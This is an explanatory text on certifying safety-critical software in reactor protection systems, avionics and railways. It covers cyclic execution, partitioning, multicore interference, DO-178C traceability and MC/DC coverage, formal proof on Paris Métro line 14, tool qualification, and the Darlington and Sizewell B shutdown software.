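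### Cyclic operation in a reactor protection system

Reactor protection systems stay close to the fixed timetable. The International Electrotechnical Commission notes in its introduction to the nuclear standard IEC 60880 that plants often need safety software only in an emergency. Many readings change at once in an emergency, so a system that reacts to each change as it arrives would have the most work then, and its engineers would have little experience of it under that load. A cyclic system reads every sensor and repeats every calculation in each cycle, whether or not anything has changed. Its load is therefore nearly the same in normal operation as in an accident, and years of normal operation provide some evidence about its timing in an emergency.

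The standard focuses on principles rather than particular techniques, so a supplier's design shows the practice more clearly. TELEPERM XS is a family of computers and software developed by Siemens for reactor protection and now sold by the French company Framatome. Larry Erin of Siemens described it to the regulator's advisers at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *ACRS Subcommittee on Plant Systems Meeting* (2000). The electronics typically had to respond within about 200 ms. The design allowed no event-driven interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop its current work to respond to an outside event. Once a cycle began, it ran to completion. The designers also ruled out multitasking and compiler optimisation.

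One adviser, Dana Powers, was not fully satisfied. The documentation discussed interrupts at length, and Erin explained that these came from the system's own fault checks and put the system into a predetermined state. Powers asked what would happen if a sensor reading caused a division by zero at the same moment as an internal interrupt. Erin replied that he was "not sure how to respond to that scenario." Excluding outside interrupts had removed many possible sequences of events, but reviewers still had to examine the internal interrupts.

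AREVA NP's *U.S. EPR Digital Protection System Topical Report* (2007) lists "cyclic, deterministic, asynchronous operation" among the TELEPERM XS principles that the NRC had approved. Asynchronous means that the separate computers run their cycles without waiting for each other. This prevents one stopped computer from holding up the rest, but it adds delay. If each computer repeats its work every 40 ms and a temperature crosses its limit just after a sensor reading, it can take up to 40 ms to reach the next reading and up to another 40 ms to produce the result. Most of the protection functions in the report pass through two layers of computers, one to process readings and one to vote, so the worst-case delay is 160 ms, ignoring the network. Functions that use neutron detectors inside the core pass through three layers and would take up to 240 ms. To keep those within 200 ms, the designer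 would have to shorten every cycle to about 33 ms and fit all the work into it.

Engineers can check timing before they build the system. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), written for a proposed British reactor, describes tools that estimate the cyclic task's longest execution time, the processor's cycle time and the percentage load on each network link. These estimates are based on the generated source code and hardware data sheets, so tests on the finished system still have to confirm them.

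Siemens's ordinary factory controllers give designers more freedom. In the S7-1500 manual, Siemens explains that a purely cyclic program gives every task the same response time, and suggests moving urgent parts into higher-priority blocks with shorter cycles. The controllers can also interrupt the program to respond to events in the process. A protection system uses none of these features and repeats a great deal of unnecessary work, which is practical because comparing readings with limits takes little computing power.

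### Sharing one aircraft computer

Airliners once carried a separate computer for almost every function. Sharing a few larger computers saves weight, wiring and power, but it puts software of different levels on the same computer. If a level D maintenance program can write to the memory of a level A flight control program, a bad pointer in the maintenance program can corrupt the flight control program, so the applicant would have to develop both to level A.

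ARINC 653, an industry specification for aircraft operating systems, divides the computer into partitions. Each partition has its own memory, and the hardware checks every access against the partition's permitted addresses. If a program tries to write elsewhere, the hardware blocks the write and the operating system can restart that partition alone. Partitions exchange data only through channels the designer sets up in advance.

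The operating system also gives each partition fixed windows in a repeating timetable. Suppose the maintenance program has 5 ms in every 40 ms. When its window closes, the operating system stops it, even if it is stuck in an endless loop, so the flight control program starts on time. A partition may schedule its tasks by priority inside its window. If those tasks overrun or interact badly, they take time only from that partition.

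The timetable reduces performance somewhat. If the maintenance program finishes after 1 ms, the other 4 ms of its window may go unused, and if a message arrives just after the window closes, it waits 35 ms for the next window. Switching partitions also takes time, and the next program may start with the cache full of the previous program's data.

Whether a level D maintenance program can safely share a computer with level A flight controls depends on how strongly the two are separated. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) sets three conditions for separating resources. A partition must not corrupt another's storage, it must not use more than its allocation of shared resources, and a hardware failure unique to it must not harm the others. The software that enforces the separation needs at least the level of the most critical program it separates, so the applicant must develop the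 operating system to level A. The applicant can then change the maintenance program without repeating all the verification of the flight controls.

### How one core slows another

A multicore processor has several processing units, or cores, on one chip, and each can run a different program at the same time. The cores usually share the larger caches, the internal connections and the main memory, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another, even if neither contains a fault and they exchange no data. For example, a flight control program may need a value it used a moment ago, but a graphics program on another core has since filled the shared cache with images and pushed the value out. The flight control program then has to read the value from main memory, and its request may wait behind the graphics program's requests on the way there.

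This breaks an assumption behind the timetable and the partitions, that 10 ms of a core's time guarantees how much work a program can do. In the schedule above, a 10% slowdown would push the second frame to 11 ms.

In 2016, University of Kansas researchers Prathap Kumar Valsan, Heechul Yun and Farzad Farshchi reserved part of a shared cache for one program, so that programs on other cores could not push out its data. Those programs still slowed it by up to 21 times, because they filled the small set of registers that track the cache's unfinished requests. In 2019, Yun and his Kansas colleague Michael Bechtel made a program on a common embedded processor run more than 300 times slower, also with a divided cache. The researchers wrote the interfering programs to cause as much delay as possible, so these figures are not typical of aircraft software. But they show that dividing the cache does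 not prevent large delays if engineers overlook another shared resource.

### The rules for multicore processors

Certification authorities set out their expectations for multicore processors in the position paper CAST-32A. The Wikipedia article *CAST-32A* dates the original version to 2014 and the revision to 2016. EASA also applied a standard review item to projects with two or more active cores, according to Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020). EASA published its further guidance, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in January 2022, and the FAA issued AC 20-193 two years later. Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* calls the two documents substantially identical.

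Both documents describe an acceptable way to comply, and an applicant may propose another. The FAA's version applies when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any of the software is at level A, B or C. It does not cover interactions between cores linked only by conventional aircraft data buses, or between cores in lock-step mode, which typically run the same program together so that the hardware can compare their results.

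The main objective is to find every interference channel, which is any property of the platform through which one program could disturb another, and to verify the remedy for each. At levels A and B, the applicant must also show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the processor can supply, and must handle failures inside the chip, if necessary with an independent safety mechanism. Neither requirement applies at level C. If nothing on the processor is above level C and the safety analysis does not require partitioning, the applicant may skip the interference analysis but must then test all the software running together.

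The partitioning determines how much testing the rest requires. If an applicant has shown that no partition exceeds its time allocation, whether the other cores are idle or all busy, it may verify each program and determine its WCET separately. Otherwise, it may do so only for programs that it has protected from interference. It must analyse the others and test them on the real processor with all the software running. The FAA considers simulation less likely to reveal errors, because interference happens through internal mechanisms that the manufacturer does not disclose.

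The guidance leaves out two features that ordinary computers routinely use. The first is moving tasks between cores while the system runs, although an applicant can still argue for a restricted form, such as choosing between arrangements it has already qualified. The second is simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA says it left this out because neither industry nor the authorities yet know enough about it to write guidance.

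### What applicants do, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to switch off every core but one, so that the multicore guidance no longer applies. The applicant must still address the inactive cores under the hardware rules, and three cores of a four-core chip go unused.

A less drastic remedy is to cap memory traffic. MemGuard, which Yun and colleagues published in 2013, gives each core a budget of memory accesses for each short period. When a core uses up its budget, the operating system can stop it until the next period. Suppose the other cores together may make 2,000 accesses per millisecond, and each access can delay the flight control program by at most 100 nanoseconds. The program then loses at most 0.2 ms in every millisecond, so work that takes 8 ms alone takes at most 10 ms. Engineers have to reserve a quarter more time to use this bound, and it fails if an access can cause a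 delay longer than 100 nanoseconds.

Applicants can look for such errors by timing a program alone, then again while a specially written program on another core makes as many requests as it can to one shared resource. They repeat this for each resource. The longest time becomes part of the evidence for the worst-case execution time (WCET). These measurements reveal only the interference channels that someone thought to stress. If another channel is found at any time in the project, the FAA expects the applicant to handle it in the same way.

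Manufacturers accept this work because they need the computing power. Microchip's *Supporting Certified Avionics in the Multicore Era* argues that single-core processors can no longer supply enough within the limits on size, weight and power consumption, though Microchip has an interest in this claim because it makes chips. Aviation Today's *multicore processors*, a page of news summaries, reports that Collins Aerospace expected its new flight control computer, Perigon, to have 20 times the processing power of an existing product. Multicore processors were among the main reasons for the expected increase, and a faster connection between circuit boards also contributed.

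By 2026, multicore systems had passed certification. The Wikipedia article records the first approval of an avionics system that runs software of different criticality under a multicore operating system. Such an approval is narrow because the evidence covers one processor with one set of settings and programs. If the manufacturer switches on another core or adds a program at level C or above, the FAA expects it to reassess how the guidance applies, and the manufacturer may have to repeat much of the interference analysis.

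## Showing that the code does what was required and nothing else

The analyses described so far can show that a flight control program never divides by zero and always finishes on time, but a program that passes all of them can still move the wrong control surface. To rule this out, the applicant must check the program against its requirements and show that it meets them all. The applicant must also show that the program does nothing else, which is harder because people cannot write tests for behaviour they have not thought of.

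### One requirement from start to finish

Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings. They rise after touchdown to put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and would be dangerous if they rose during take-off. Suppose the software must deploy the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and at least one main landing gear is compressed, and keep them down otherwise. (Real aircraft have more conditions.) DO-178C calls this rule a high-level requirement.

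Designers then write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. One requirement might be that `deploy` is true exactly when `armed` is true and at least one of `left_down` and `right_down` is true. Another might be that a gear counts as compressed only after its sensor has indicated compression for five consecutive cycles, so that a brief electrical fault does not raise the spoilers.

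The high-level requirement does not specify five cycles, so this is a derived requirement. Holloway and Graydon explain that the applicant must pass derived requirements to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Those engineers may object to the delay. If a cycle lasts 20 ms, the spoilers rise up to a tenth of a second later, and an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels seven metres in that time.

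The code for the first low-level requirement is one line:

```c
deploy = armed && (left_down || right_down);
```

A tester uses the requirements to work out what the program should do in normal and abnormal situations, including when a sensor gives an impossible reading. If the tester took the expected results from the code instead, the tests would confirm whatever the programmer had written. Reviewers check that every requirement has enough tests, and then measure how much of the code those tests executed. At levels A and B, someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

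### Following the links in both directions

Throughout development, the team records which high-level requirement each low-level requirement serves, which code implements it and which tests check it. These links are called traceability. Reviewers follow them from the requirements down to the code and tests to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and from the code back up to find code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

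If a programmer writes a routine that raises the spoilers whenever a test switch is on, and forgets to remove it after laboratory use, every requirements-based test will still pass because none turns the switch on. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide written for the previous version of DO-178, lists this as one reason why testing against requirements is not enough. The main defence is the upward links, which let a reviewer check which requirement each routine serves. This check is feasible because a program has a finite number of routines, even though it can have any number of unwanted behaviours.

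The defence depends on careful linking. A hurried engineer might link the leftover routine to the spoiler requirement because both concern spoilers. Structural coverage analysis gives the team another chance to notice it. A tool records which code runs during the requirements-based tests, and the leftover routine never does. The team then has to find out why, and there are four usual answers:

- The tests are incomplete. The tester goes back to the requirements and adds the missing ones.
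- A requirement is missing. The team writes it, has it reviewed and tests the code against it.
- The code is dead, which means that it serves no requirement. The programmer removes it.
- The code is deactivated, which means that it has a requirement but is not for use in flight, as with a maintenance function. The applicant shows that it cannot run by accident.

In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, a study for the FAA, Boeing engineer Chilenski (2001) advised against writing a test just to execute code that earlier tests missed. This is the easiest way to close the gap, but such a test shows only what the program does, not what it ought to do. The most common cause of gaps he had noticed was a design decision that nobody had written down. Most of those decisions should have become derived requirements, and because they hadn't, the safety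 engineers had never seen them.

Chilenski also showed why good requirements-based tests can miss part of a program. In one example, a program takes three lengths and reports whether they form a triangle and, if so, what type. One programmer first checks whether the triangle is possible, so a single test with sides of 1, 2 and 5 exercises the rejection. Another decides the type first, then checks separately for each type whether the triangle is possible. The same test then exercises only the check for triangles with three unequal sides and would miss a fault in the check for two equal sides. Both programs have the same requirements, and the tester may not know which one the programmer wrote.

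### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

DO-178C sets three grades of structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

The spoiler line is a decision with three conditions. Call them A (armed), B (left gear compressed) and C (right gear compressed), and write T for true and F for false. One test is enough to execute the statement. Two tests, TTF and FTF, make the decision come out both ways, but a program that ignored the landing gear completely would pass both. MC/DC needs four:

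| Test | A: armed | B: left gear | C: right gear | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different results, which shows that A can affect the result on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C. Exhaustive testing would take eight tests instead of these four. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need only 11 tests for MC/DC.

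Some decisions cannot meet this strict form of MC/DC. In "(X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B)", changing the truth of "X = 0" always changes the truth of "X ≠ 0" too. Chilenski compared the strict form with two looser ones. The loosest, masking MC/DC, allows other conditions to change if this cannot affect the result. He examined logical expressions from five level A systems and found that masking MC/DC detected wrong logic nearly as well as the strict form and was easier to satisfy. He recommended it as the standard form, and the definition in DO-178C now permits it.

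### What MC/DC finds and misses

Chilenski treated an error as a program that computes the wrong logical function. There are 256 possible functions of three conditions, so 255 are wrong. Each test eliminates half of the remaining functions. One test, enough for statement coverage, leaves 127 wrong functions undetected (50%). Two tests leave 63 (25%), and the four MC/DC tests leave 15 (6%).

This calculation treats every wrong function as equally likely, but programmers make some mistakes much more often than others. Suppose the programmer forgets the brackets and writes `armed && left_down || right_down`. The C language reads this as `(armed && left_down) || right_down`, which deploys the spoilers whenever the right gear is compressed, even if the pilot has not armed them, so they would rise on every take-off. Yet the faulty line gives the correct answer on all four tests in the table. Replacing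 FTF with FFT gives another set of four tests that satisfies MC/DC, and this set exposes the fault. A test based on an ordinary take-off, with the spoilers not armed and both gears compressed, would also expose it.

The way a programmer arranges the code also matters, as Ajitha Rajan, Michael Whalen and Mats Heimdahl showed in 2008. Suppose the programmer splits the spoiler line in two:

```c
on_ground = left_down || right_down;
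deploy = armed && on_ground;
```

Three tests, TFF, TTF and FFT, now satisfy MC/DC for both lines. If the first line wrongly ignored the right gear, `deploy` would still have the correct value in all three. An aircraft that landed on its right wheels first would then get no spoilers until the left wheels touched down. The program does the same job as before but needs fewer tests, which can miss a fault that the original four would have found.

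Experiments on whether tests designed to meet coverage criteria find more errors have given mixed results. In 2000, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson tested the attitude control software of a small science satellite, HETE-2. They ran functional tests, then added tests to reach modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The added tests found important errors that the functional tests could not have found, but the work took about 40% of the total testing time. Gregory Gay and colleagues (2015) automatically generated tests for seven example systems. Tests generated only to satisfy a coverage criterion often found no more faults than the same number of random tests, and sometimes fewer. Subsets of random tests chosen to achieve coverage found up to 13.5% more faults than tests generated directly for coverage.

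Many developers doubt that MC/DC is worth its cost. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey of the aviation software industry in which many considered it difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Defenders usually reply that MC/DC was never meant mainly to find faults. Chilenski says its main purpose is to reveal weaknesses in the requirements and the tests derived from them. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and object even to the phrase "MC/DC testing".

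Gay's results fit this reply, since coverage worked better as a check on existing tests than as a target for new ones. But the benefit it describes is harder to measure, because fault-finding experiments don't count the missing requirements that coverage reveals. One study suggests people find most problems by reading. George Romanski and Mike DeWalt, working for the FAA, examined problem reports from 13 projects with 250,000 lines of code in total. Engineers had found 77% of the problems through analysis, review and observation, and the rest through structural coverage and all forms of testing.

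Coverage is informative only because an ordinary program takes different branches in different situations. A neural network typically executes nearly the same code for every input, so coverage provides little information about it.

### A wider choice on the railways

The railway standard gives suppliers more freedom. CENELEC lists five coverage measures in Table A.21 of EN 50716:

| Measure | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
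|---|---|---|
| Statement | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Branch | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Compound condition | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Data flow | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Path | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Branch coverage corresponds roughly to decision coverage in aviation. Compound condition coverage, the nearest to MC/DC, examines the individual conditions inside a decision. Data flow coverage checks that the tests exercise the routes from where the program sets a value to where it uses that value. Path coverage requires testing every route through the code, which is rarely practical because 20 independent yes-or-no decisions in a row produce more than a million paths.

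At SIL 3 and 4, a supplier that measures coverage on individual components should either use path coverage or combine branch coverage with compound condition or data flow coverage. It may instead measure any one of these four types of coverage on the integrated software. A supplier can therefore develop an interlocking to SIL 4 without measuring whether each condition affects its decision, which an applicant at level A must always do. The standard requires a figure for coverage from SIL 1 upward but sets no minimum, and a note says that a high percentage is usually difficult to achieve. If some of the code is impracticable to test, the supplier must use another technique, such as static analysis, to show that it is correct.

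### Paris Métro line 14

A proof can cover every combination of inputs, so it would have found the missing brackets. The best-known project to replace tests with proofs on a large scale is line 14 of the Paris Métro, called Météor during construction. It opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical part of the line's control software with the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised.

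In the B method, engineers first write an abstract model with variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement that must always be true. Suppose p is a train's position and L is the furthest point it may reach. The invariant is p ≤ L. An operation moves the train forward by a distance d, on condition that p + d ≤ L. The tool then generates a proof obligation, a logical statement that somebody has to prove before the work can continue:

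if p ≤ L and p + d ≤ L, then p + d ≤ L

This obligation is obviously true. If the engineer forgets the condition on the move, the obligation becomes "if p ≤ L, then p + d ≤ L". That is false when p is 90, L is 100 and d is 20, so the proof fails and the engineer discovers the omission before any code exists.

The engineers then replace the abstract model with a more detailed one. This step, called refinement, requires further proofs that the detailed model does only what the abstract one allows. They repeat it until the model contains only simple constructs such as assignments and loops, without pointers or dynamic allocation. A translator then turns the model into Ada. Because each level is proven to refine the one above it, the proofs provide much of the traceability.

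Abrial later published figures for line 14 and for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport, which followed it:

| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share needing human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

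On line 14, people therefore had to guide about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 every working day. These figures exclude the work of writing the models in a form the prover could handle.

Matra dropped unit tests, which test individual routines, for the software it had proved, but still tested the complete system in the laboratory and on the line. Patrick Behm and colleagues at Matra reported in 1999 that those tests had found no faults in the proved software and that none had appeared since the line opened. In 2007, engineers at ClearSy, the company that develops the main B tool, wrote that the software was still in its first version and that nobody had found a bug.

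Both accounts come from companies with an interest in B, but nine years without a correction is an impressive record for a program of this size. The proofs may not be the only reason for it, since the same team also reviewed and tested the system with great care. The proofs couldn't show that engineers had correctly translated the written requirements into the first model, so people had to judge that. They also didn't cover errors introduced below the Ada code, by the compiler or hardware. For those, Matra relied on a specially coded processor that attached check values to the data and forced a safe stop if an error corrupted them.

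### Unit proofs at Airbus, and the rules on proof

Airbus also replaced some unit tests with proofs, but it proved ordinary C code after programmers had written it. For level A software on the A380, engineers used Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission. They wrote each function's low-level requirements as logical statements about its inputs and results, and the tool tried to prove that the function satisfied them. For the spoiler line, the statement would be that `deploy` is true exactly when A and (B or C) is true. If a function contains a loop, an engineer may also have to supply a statement that stays true on every pass. Airbus still tested the integrated software, because a proof about the source code doesn't cover the compiler or the hardware.

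Airbus did this under DO-178B, which contained little guidance on proof. The 2011 supplement DO-333 set rules for using proof. The notation must have a precise meaning, and the method must never report that a property holds when it might not. The applicant must justify every assumption. If the proof concerns source code, the applicant must also show that the compiler preserves the proven properties, or test the object code. Some testing on the real computer is always necessary.

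Without unit tests, the applicant has no test runs from which to measure structural coverage, so DO-333 requires other evidence that nothing is missing or superfluous. The applicant must show that the proofs cover each requirement fully and that the set of requirements is complete. Showing completeness is a demanding addition, since the ordinary route through DO-178C has no objective that directly requires it. The applicant must also look for unintended data flows and for code that cannot be traced to any requirement.

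The railway standard, EN 50716, is stricter. At SIL 3 and 4, its Table A.5 lists formal proof and static analysis as highly recommended and dynamic testing as mandatory. Both approved combinations include testing and coverage, and the supplier chooses only between adding proof and adding static analysis. Read literally, the table lets a proof replace static analysis but not the component tests that Matra dropped. A supplier that wanted to drop those tests today would have to persuade its assessor that tests at a later stage were enough.

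### When a tool needs evidence of its own

Much of this work depends on tools, and a faulty coverage analyser might report that the tests executed code they never reached. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when the applicant uses it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody checks its output. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they check its output by testing the object code.

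DO-330, the companion document on tools, defines five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do:

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its output also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
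| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A generator that turns diagrams into flight code belongs in the first row, and a coverage analyser belongs in the last. An analyser that proves overflow cannot occur belongs in the middle row if the applicant uses the proof to justify leaving overflow checks out of the program. The last row is lenient because a tool that can only miss errors does harm only if the program already contains one.

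According to Holloway and Graydon, an applicant at TQL-5 must define what the tool has to do in the project and show that the installed tool does it. The applicant doesn't have to provide evidence about how the tool works internally. TQL-4 adds detailed tool requirements and tests against them, and TQL-3 adds checks of the tool's source code. At TQL-1, the work is comparable to developing level A software. Many applicants therefore prefer to check a code generator's output rather than qualify the generator, even though the generator was meant to save them work.

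### The argument DO-178C leaves unstated

An applicant who has done all this holds many documents showing that the team met its objectives. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument that links those objectives to safety. They wrote it as an assurance case, which states a conclusion, the premises that support it, and why those premises support it. To avoid inventing an argument, they used the standard's wording wherever they could and did not guess at missing reasons.

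Their main argument for level D is that the software performs its function with acceptable safety because the high-level requirements correctly develop the system's requirements and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. A second argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as adequate planning, version control and quality assurance.

Inferring that correct code is safe is the weakest step, because it relies on the separate safety process. If that process leaves out a requirement, the trace links may still be complete and the coverage perfect. Code that implements a wrong requirement passes verification just as easily, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

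The objectives that level A adds to those of level B, including MC/DC, all concern confidence in the evidence and leave the main argument unchanged. This bears on an old criticism that certification accepts proof of a good process in place of evidence about the product. John McDermid of the University of York argued in 2001 that nobody had shown that the prescribed processes deliver the integrity claimed for them. A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by Daniel Jackson, recommended in 2007 that developers state explicit claims about each system and support them with direct evidence.

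The criticism is only partly fair to DO-178C. The two main premises are about the product, and the test results, proofs and coverage measurements all concern the actual program. The choice of objectives is harder to defend. Holloway and Graydon report that members of the DO-178C committee broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them, and agreed even less on which levels each should apply to. They suggest this may help explain why applicants find some assessors stricter than others.

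They also concluded that the argument can be judged properly only for a particular product, using its requirements and test results. This supports the FAA's practice of approving software one product at a time. Their work contributed to an FAA effort to let applicants choose to meet a few "overarching properties" instead of the long list of objectives. The three properties that resulted are that the developers have correctly defined what the system should do, that the system does it, and that any part this definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

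## Getting a digital reactor protection system accepted

A reactor trip system does much less than a flight control computer. It only has to compare readings with limits, wait briefly to rule out electrical noise, and vote on whether to shut down the reactor. Engineers built this logic from relays and analogue circuits for decades, and a digital version can be short enough for people to read in full.

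Regulators fear common-cause failure most. A plant often has four channels, each with its own sensors, power supply and computer, and the reactor trips if any two channels signal a trip. Suppose worn parts make each channel fail on one demand in a thousand. The system misses a trip only if at least three channels fail together, and the chance of that is about 4 × (10⁻³)³, or four in a billion. Now suppose all four computers run the same program, which gives the wrong answer on one demand in ten thousand. Because the four channels receive nearly the same readings, they all fail together, so the chance of missing a trip is one in ten thousand, and adding more channels that run the same program would not reduce it.

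### From separation to a backup

The designer first separates the category A functions from everything else. At the Canadian plant described below, each channel has one computer for trip decisions and another for displays and tests. Wassyng and Lawford (2003) explain in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* that this separation leaves the trip computer with only safety functions.

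The supplier then develops the trip software under IEC 60880, usually as a cyclic program. When the standard's first edition appeared in 1986, there was hardly any other guidance for computers with a safety role. The second edition, from 2006, includes a clause on defences against common-cause failure due to software. The International Electrotechnical Commission has since worked on a third edition.

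Next, people outside the supplier's team examine the product. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes a common position, shared with other regulators, that an assessment cannot be limited to verifying and testing the finished code. British operators divide the work into two "legs", an approach EDF Energy (2024) still uses. The first examines how well the manufacturer developed the product. In the second, the operator or its agent checks the product independently, using methods such as static analysis, commissioning tests and statistical testing.

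The operator also keeps its reliability claim modest. Supporting a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible but slow. Each realistic demand is a simulated accident in which temperatures and pressures change over several minutes. At five minutes each, the tests would take one rig 160 days. If the system fails once and nobody changes the program, the number of demands needed rises to about 66,000.

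Finally, the plant gets a backup that works differently, because even a pfd of 10⁻⁴ may not be low enough for accidents that are fairly likely.

### Darlington: software that nobody could review

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two shutdown systems. The first drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The second injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons, into the water around the fuel. These shutdown systems were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to rely on software. The operator, Ontario Hydro, developed them with the reactors' designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

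*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) draws on 1992 interviews with people on both sides of the dispute that followed. It reports that the two systems ran on different makes of computer and were programmed in different languages, FORTRAN and Pascal. Each system had three channels and used two-out-of-three voting. Each had to be available at least 99.9% of the time and to detect every accident on the list by two different kinds of measurement.

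The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), told Ontario Hydro in 1982 that it had no objection in principle, but asked it to keep the system as simple as past designs. In 1985, the AECB complained that programmers had started coding before the specification came out. Two years later it hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who judged the software inadequate for its purpose and recommended restructuring it. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused because their code had a good test history, nobody had found a safety problem in it, and they thought a rewrite would be more dangerous.

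By January 1989, Parnas was objecting that the software could not be reviewed. He could not say that it was unsafe, because the documentation did not let anyone determine what the software did in every case. He proposed a solution that left the code largely unchanged.

One team rewrote the requirements as tables. A second team worked from the code and wrote a table for each routine, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. A third, independent of the second, compared the two sets. The analysts then had to find out whether each mathematical difference would change the system's behaviour (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, 2011). They presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough that an independent consultant moderated.

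The table below is a simplified version of one that Wassyng and Lawford give from the later redesign. Operators can request any of three special limits on neutron power, and the software has to choose which one applies.

| Low-power limit | Abnormal limit 2 | Abnormal limit 1 | Limit to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Either | Either | Low-power |
| Cancelled | Requested | Either | Abnormal 2 |
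| Cancelled | Cancelled | Requested | Abnormal 1 |
| Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Normal |

Three yes-or-no selections have eight combinations. The rows cover four, two, one and one of them, so every combination fits exactly one row. Now suppose a programmer checks abnormal limit 1 before abnormal limit 2. The program will use the wrong limit when operators have requested both, and a table written from the code will differ from the one above. A tester might never try that combination. The notation also forces decisions that English lets people avoid. Each abnormal limit has an "on" and an "off" button, and a table for the buttons needs a row for an operator who presses both. (The limit then counts as requested.)

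### What the Darlington inspection found and cost

The work took about 35 person-years, with up to 30 people on it at once. The team did the proofs by hand and used a spreadsheet to draw the tables. The specifications, code and proofs for each system filled 25 three-inch binders. Wassyng joined as a contractor for six weeks but stayed for nearly ten months. Yet apart from comments, the first system's listing had only 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembly language, according to figures that Ontario Hydro and the AECB gave Craigen and colleagues.

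The participants disagreed about what they had gained. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements at AECL, recalled no major discrepancies and thought the proofs did little except convince the regulator. Parnas said that the review had found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and that an ambiguity in the documentation had caused it. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the work did uncover discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in a few cases where safety was at stake. Nancy Leveson, whom Ontario Hydro had hired, considered the code reviewable. A separate analysis worked backward from dangerous outcomes to possible causes in the code. It found no error that could lead to a hazard, but it still prompted 42 changes.

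The AECB allowed the first reactor to run at low power in November 1989 and at full power in February 1990. It wrote to Ontario Hydro that the software, "while acceptable for the present, is unsuitable in the longer term", and asked for a redesign. Until the redesign, the licence allowed no changes to the software, because each one might have required repeating the whole inspection.

Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save C$1 million. The shutdown computers cost about C$16 million, a quarter of it for verification. The larger loss came from the delay, which Craigen and colleagues put at at least two or three months and perhaps as much as a year. Each month cost C$20 million in interest, so the total was between C$40 million and C$240 million. Software may not have caused all of the delay, since Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings had also held the station up. The company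 considered going back to hardware, but the specialised parts would have taken a year to obtain.

### Designing the next version for inspection

For the redesign, Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote their own standard and agreed on the process with the regulator beforehand. Designers listed the changes they expected and confined each one to a single module. They also proved the code correct for a range of values of each constant, so engineers could later adjust a trip limit within its range without a new proof. Each routine read all its inputs, did its calculations, and then wrote its outputs, because mixing these steps makes the mathematics much harder. Analysts verified the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which replaced one very large comparison with two smaller ones.

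The regulator inspected only a slice of the finished system, from requirements to code. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to prepare all of them equally well. Wassyng and colleagues consider the new method far more effective than the original inspection. They are not neutral, since Wassyng and Lawford both worked on the project as consultants, but their explanation is persuasive. The first team had to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished code, while the second recorded its reasoning during development.

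### Sizewell B: a much larger program

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on England's east coast, has a computer-based primary protection system that covers every fault in the station's design basis. The system has four channels and uses two-out-of-four voting. Westinghouse supplied the system to the operator, Nuclear Electric.

The program is much larger than Darlington's. The 2013 Shape of Code blog post *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* quotes published figures of about 100,000 unique lines for the protection functions, excluding comments, with 10,000 to 40,000 lines on a typical processor. The total is roughly 40 times the executable code in Darlington's first shutdown system, though methods of counting lines vary. One person can no longer realistically read such a program from beginning to end.

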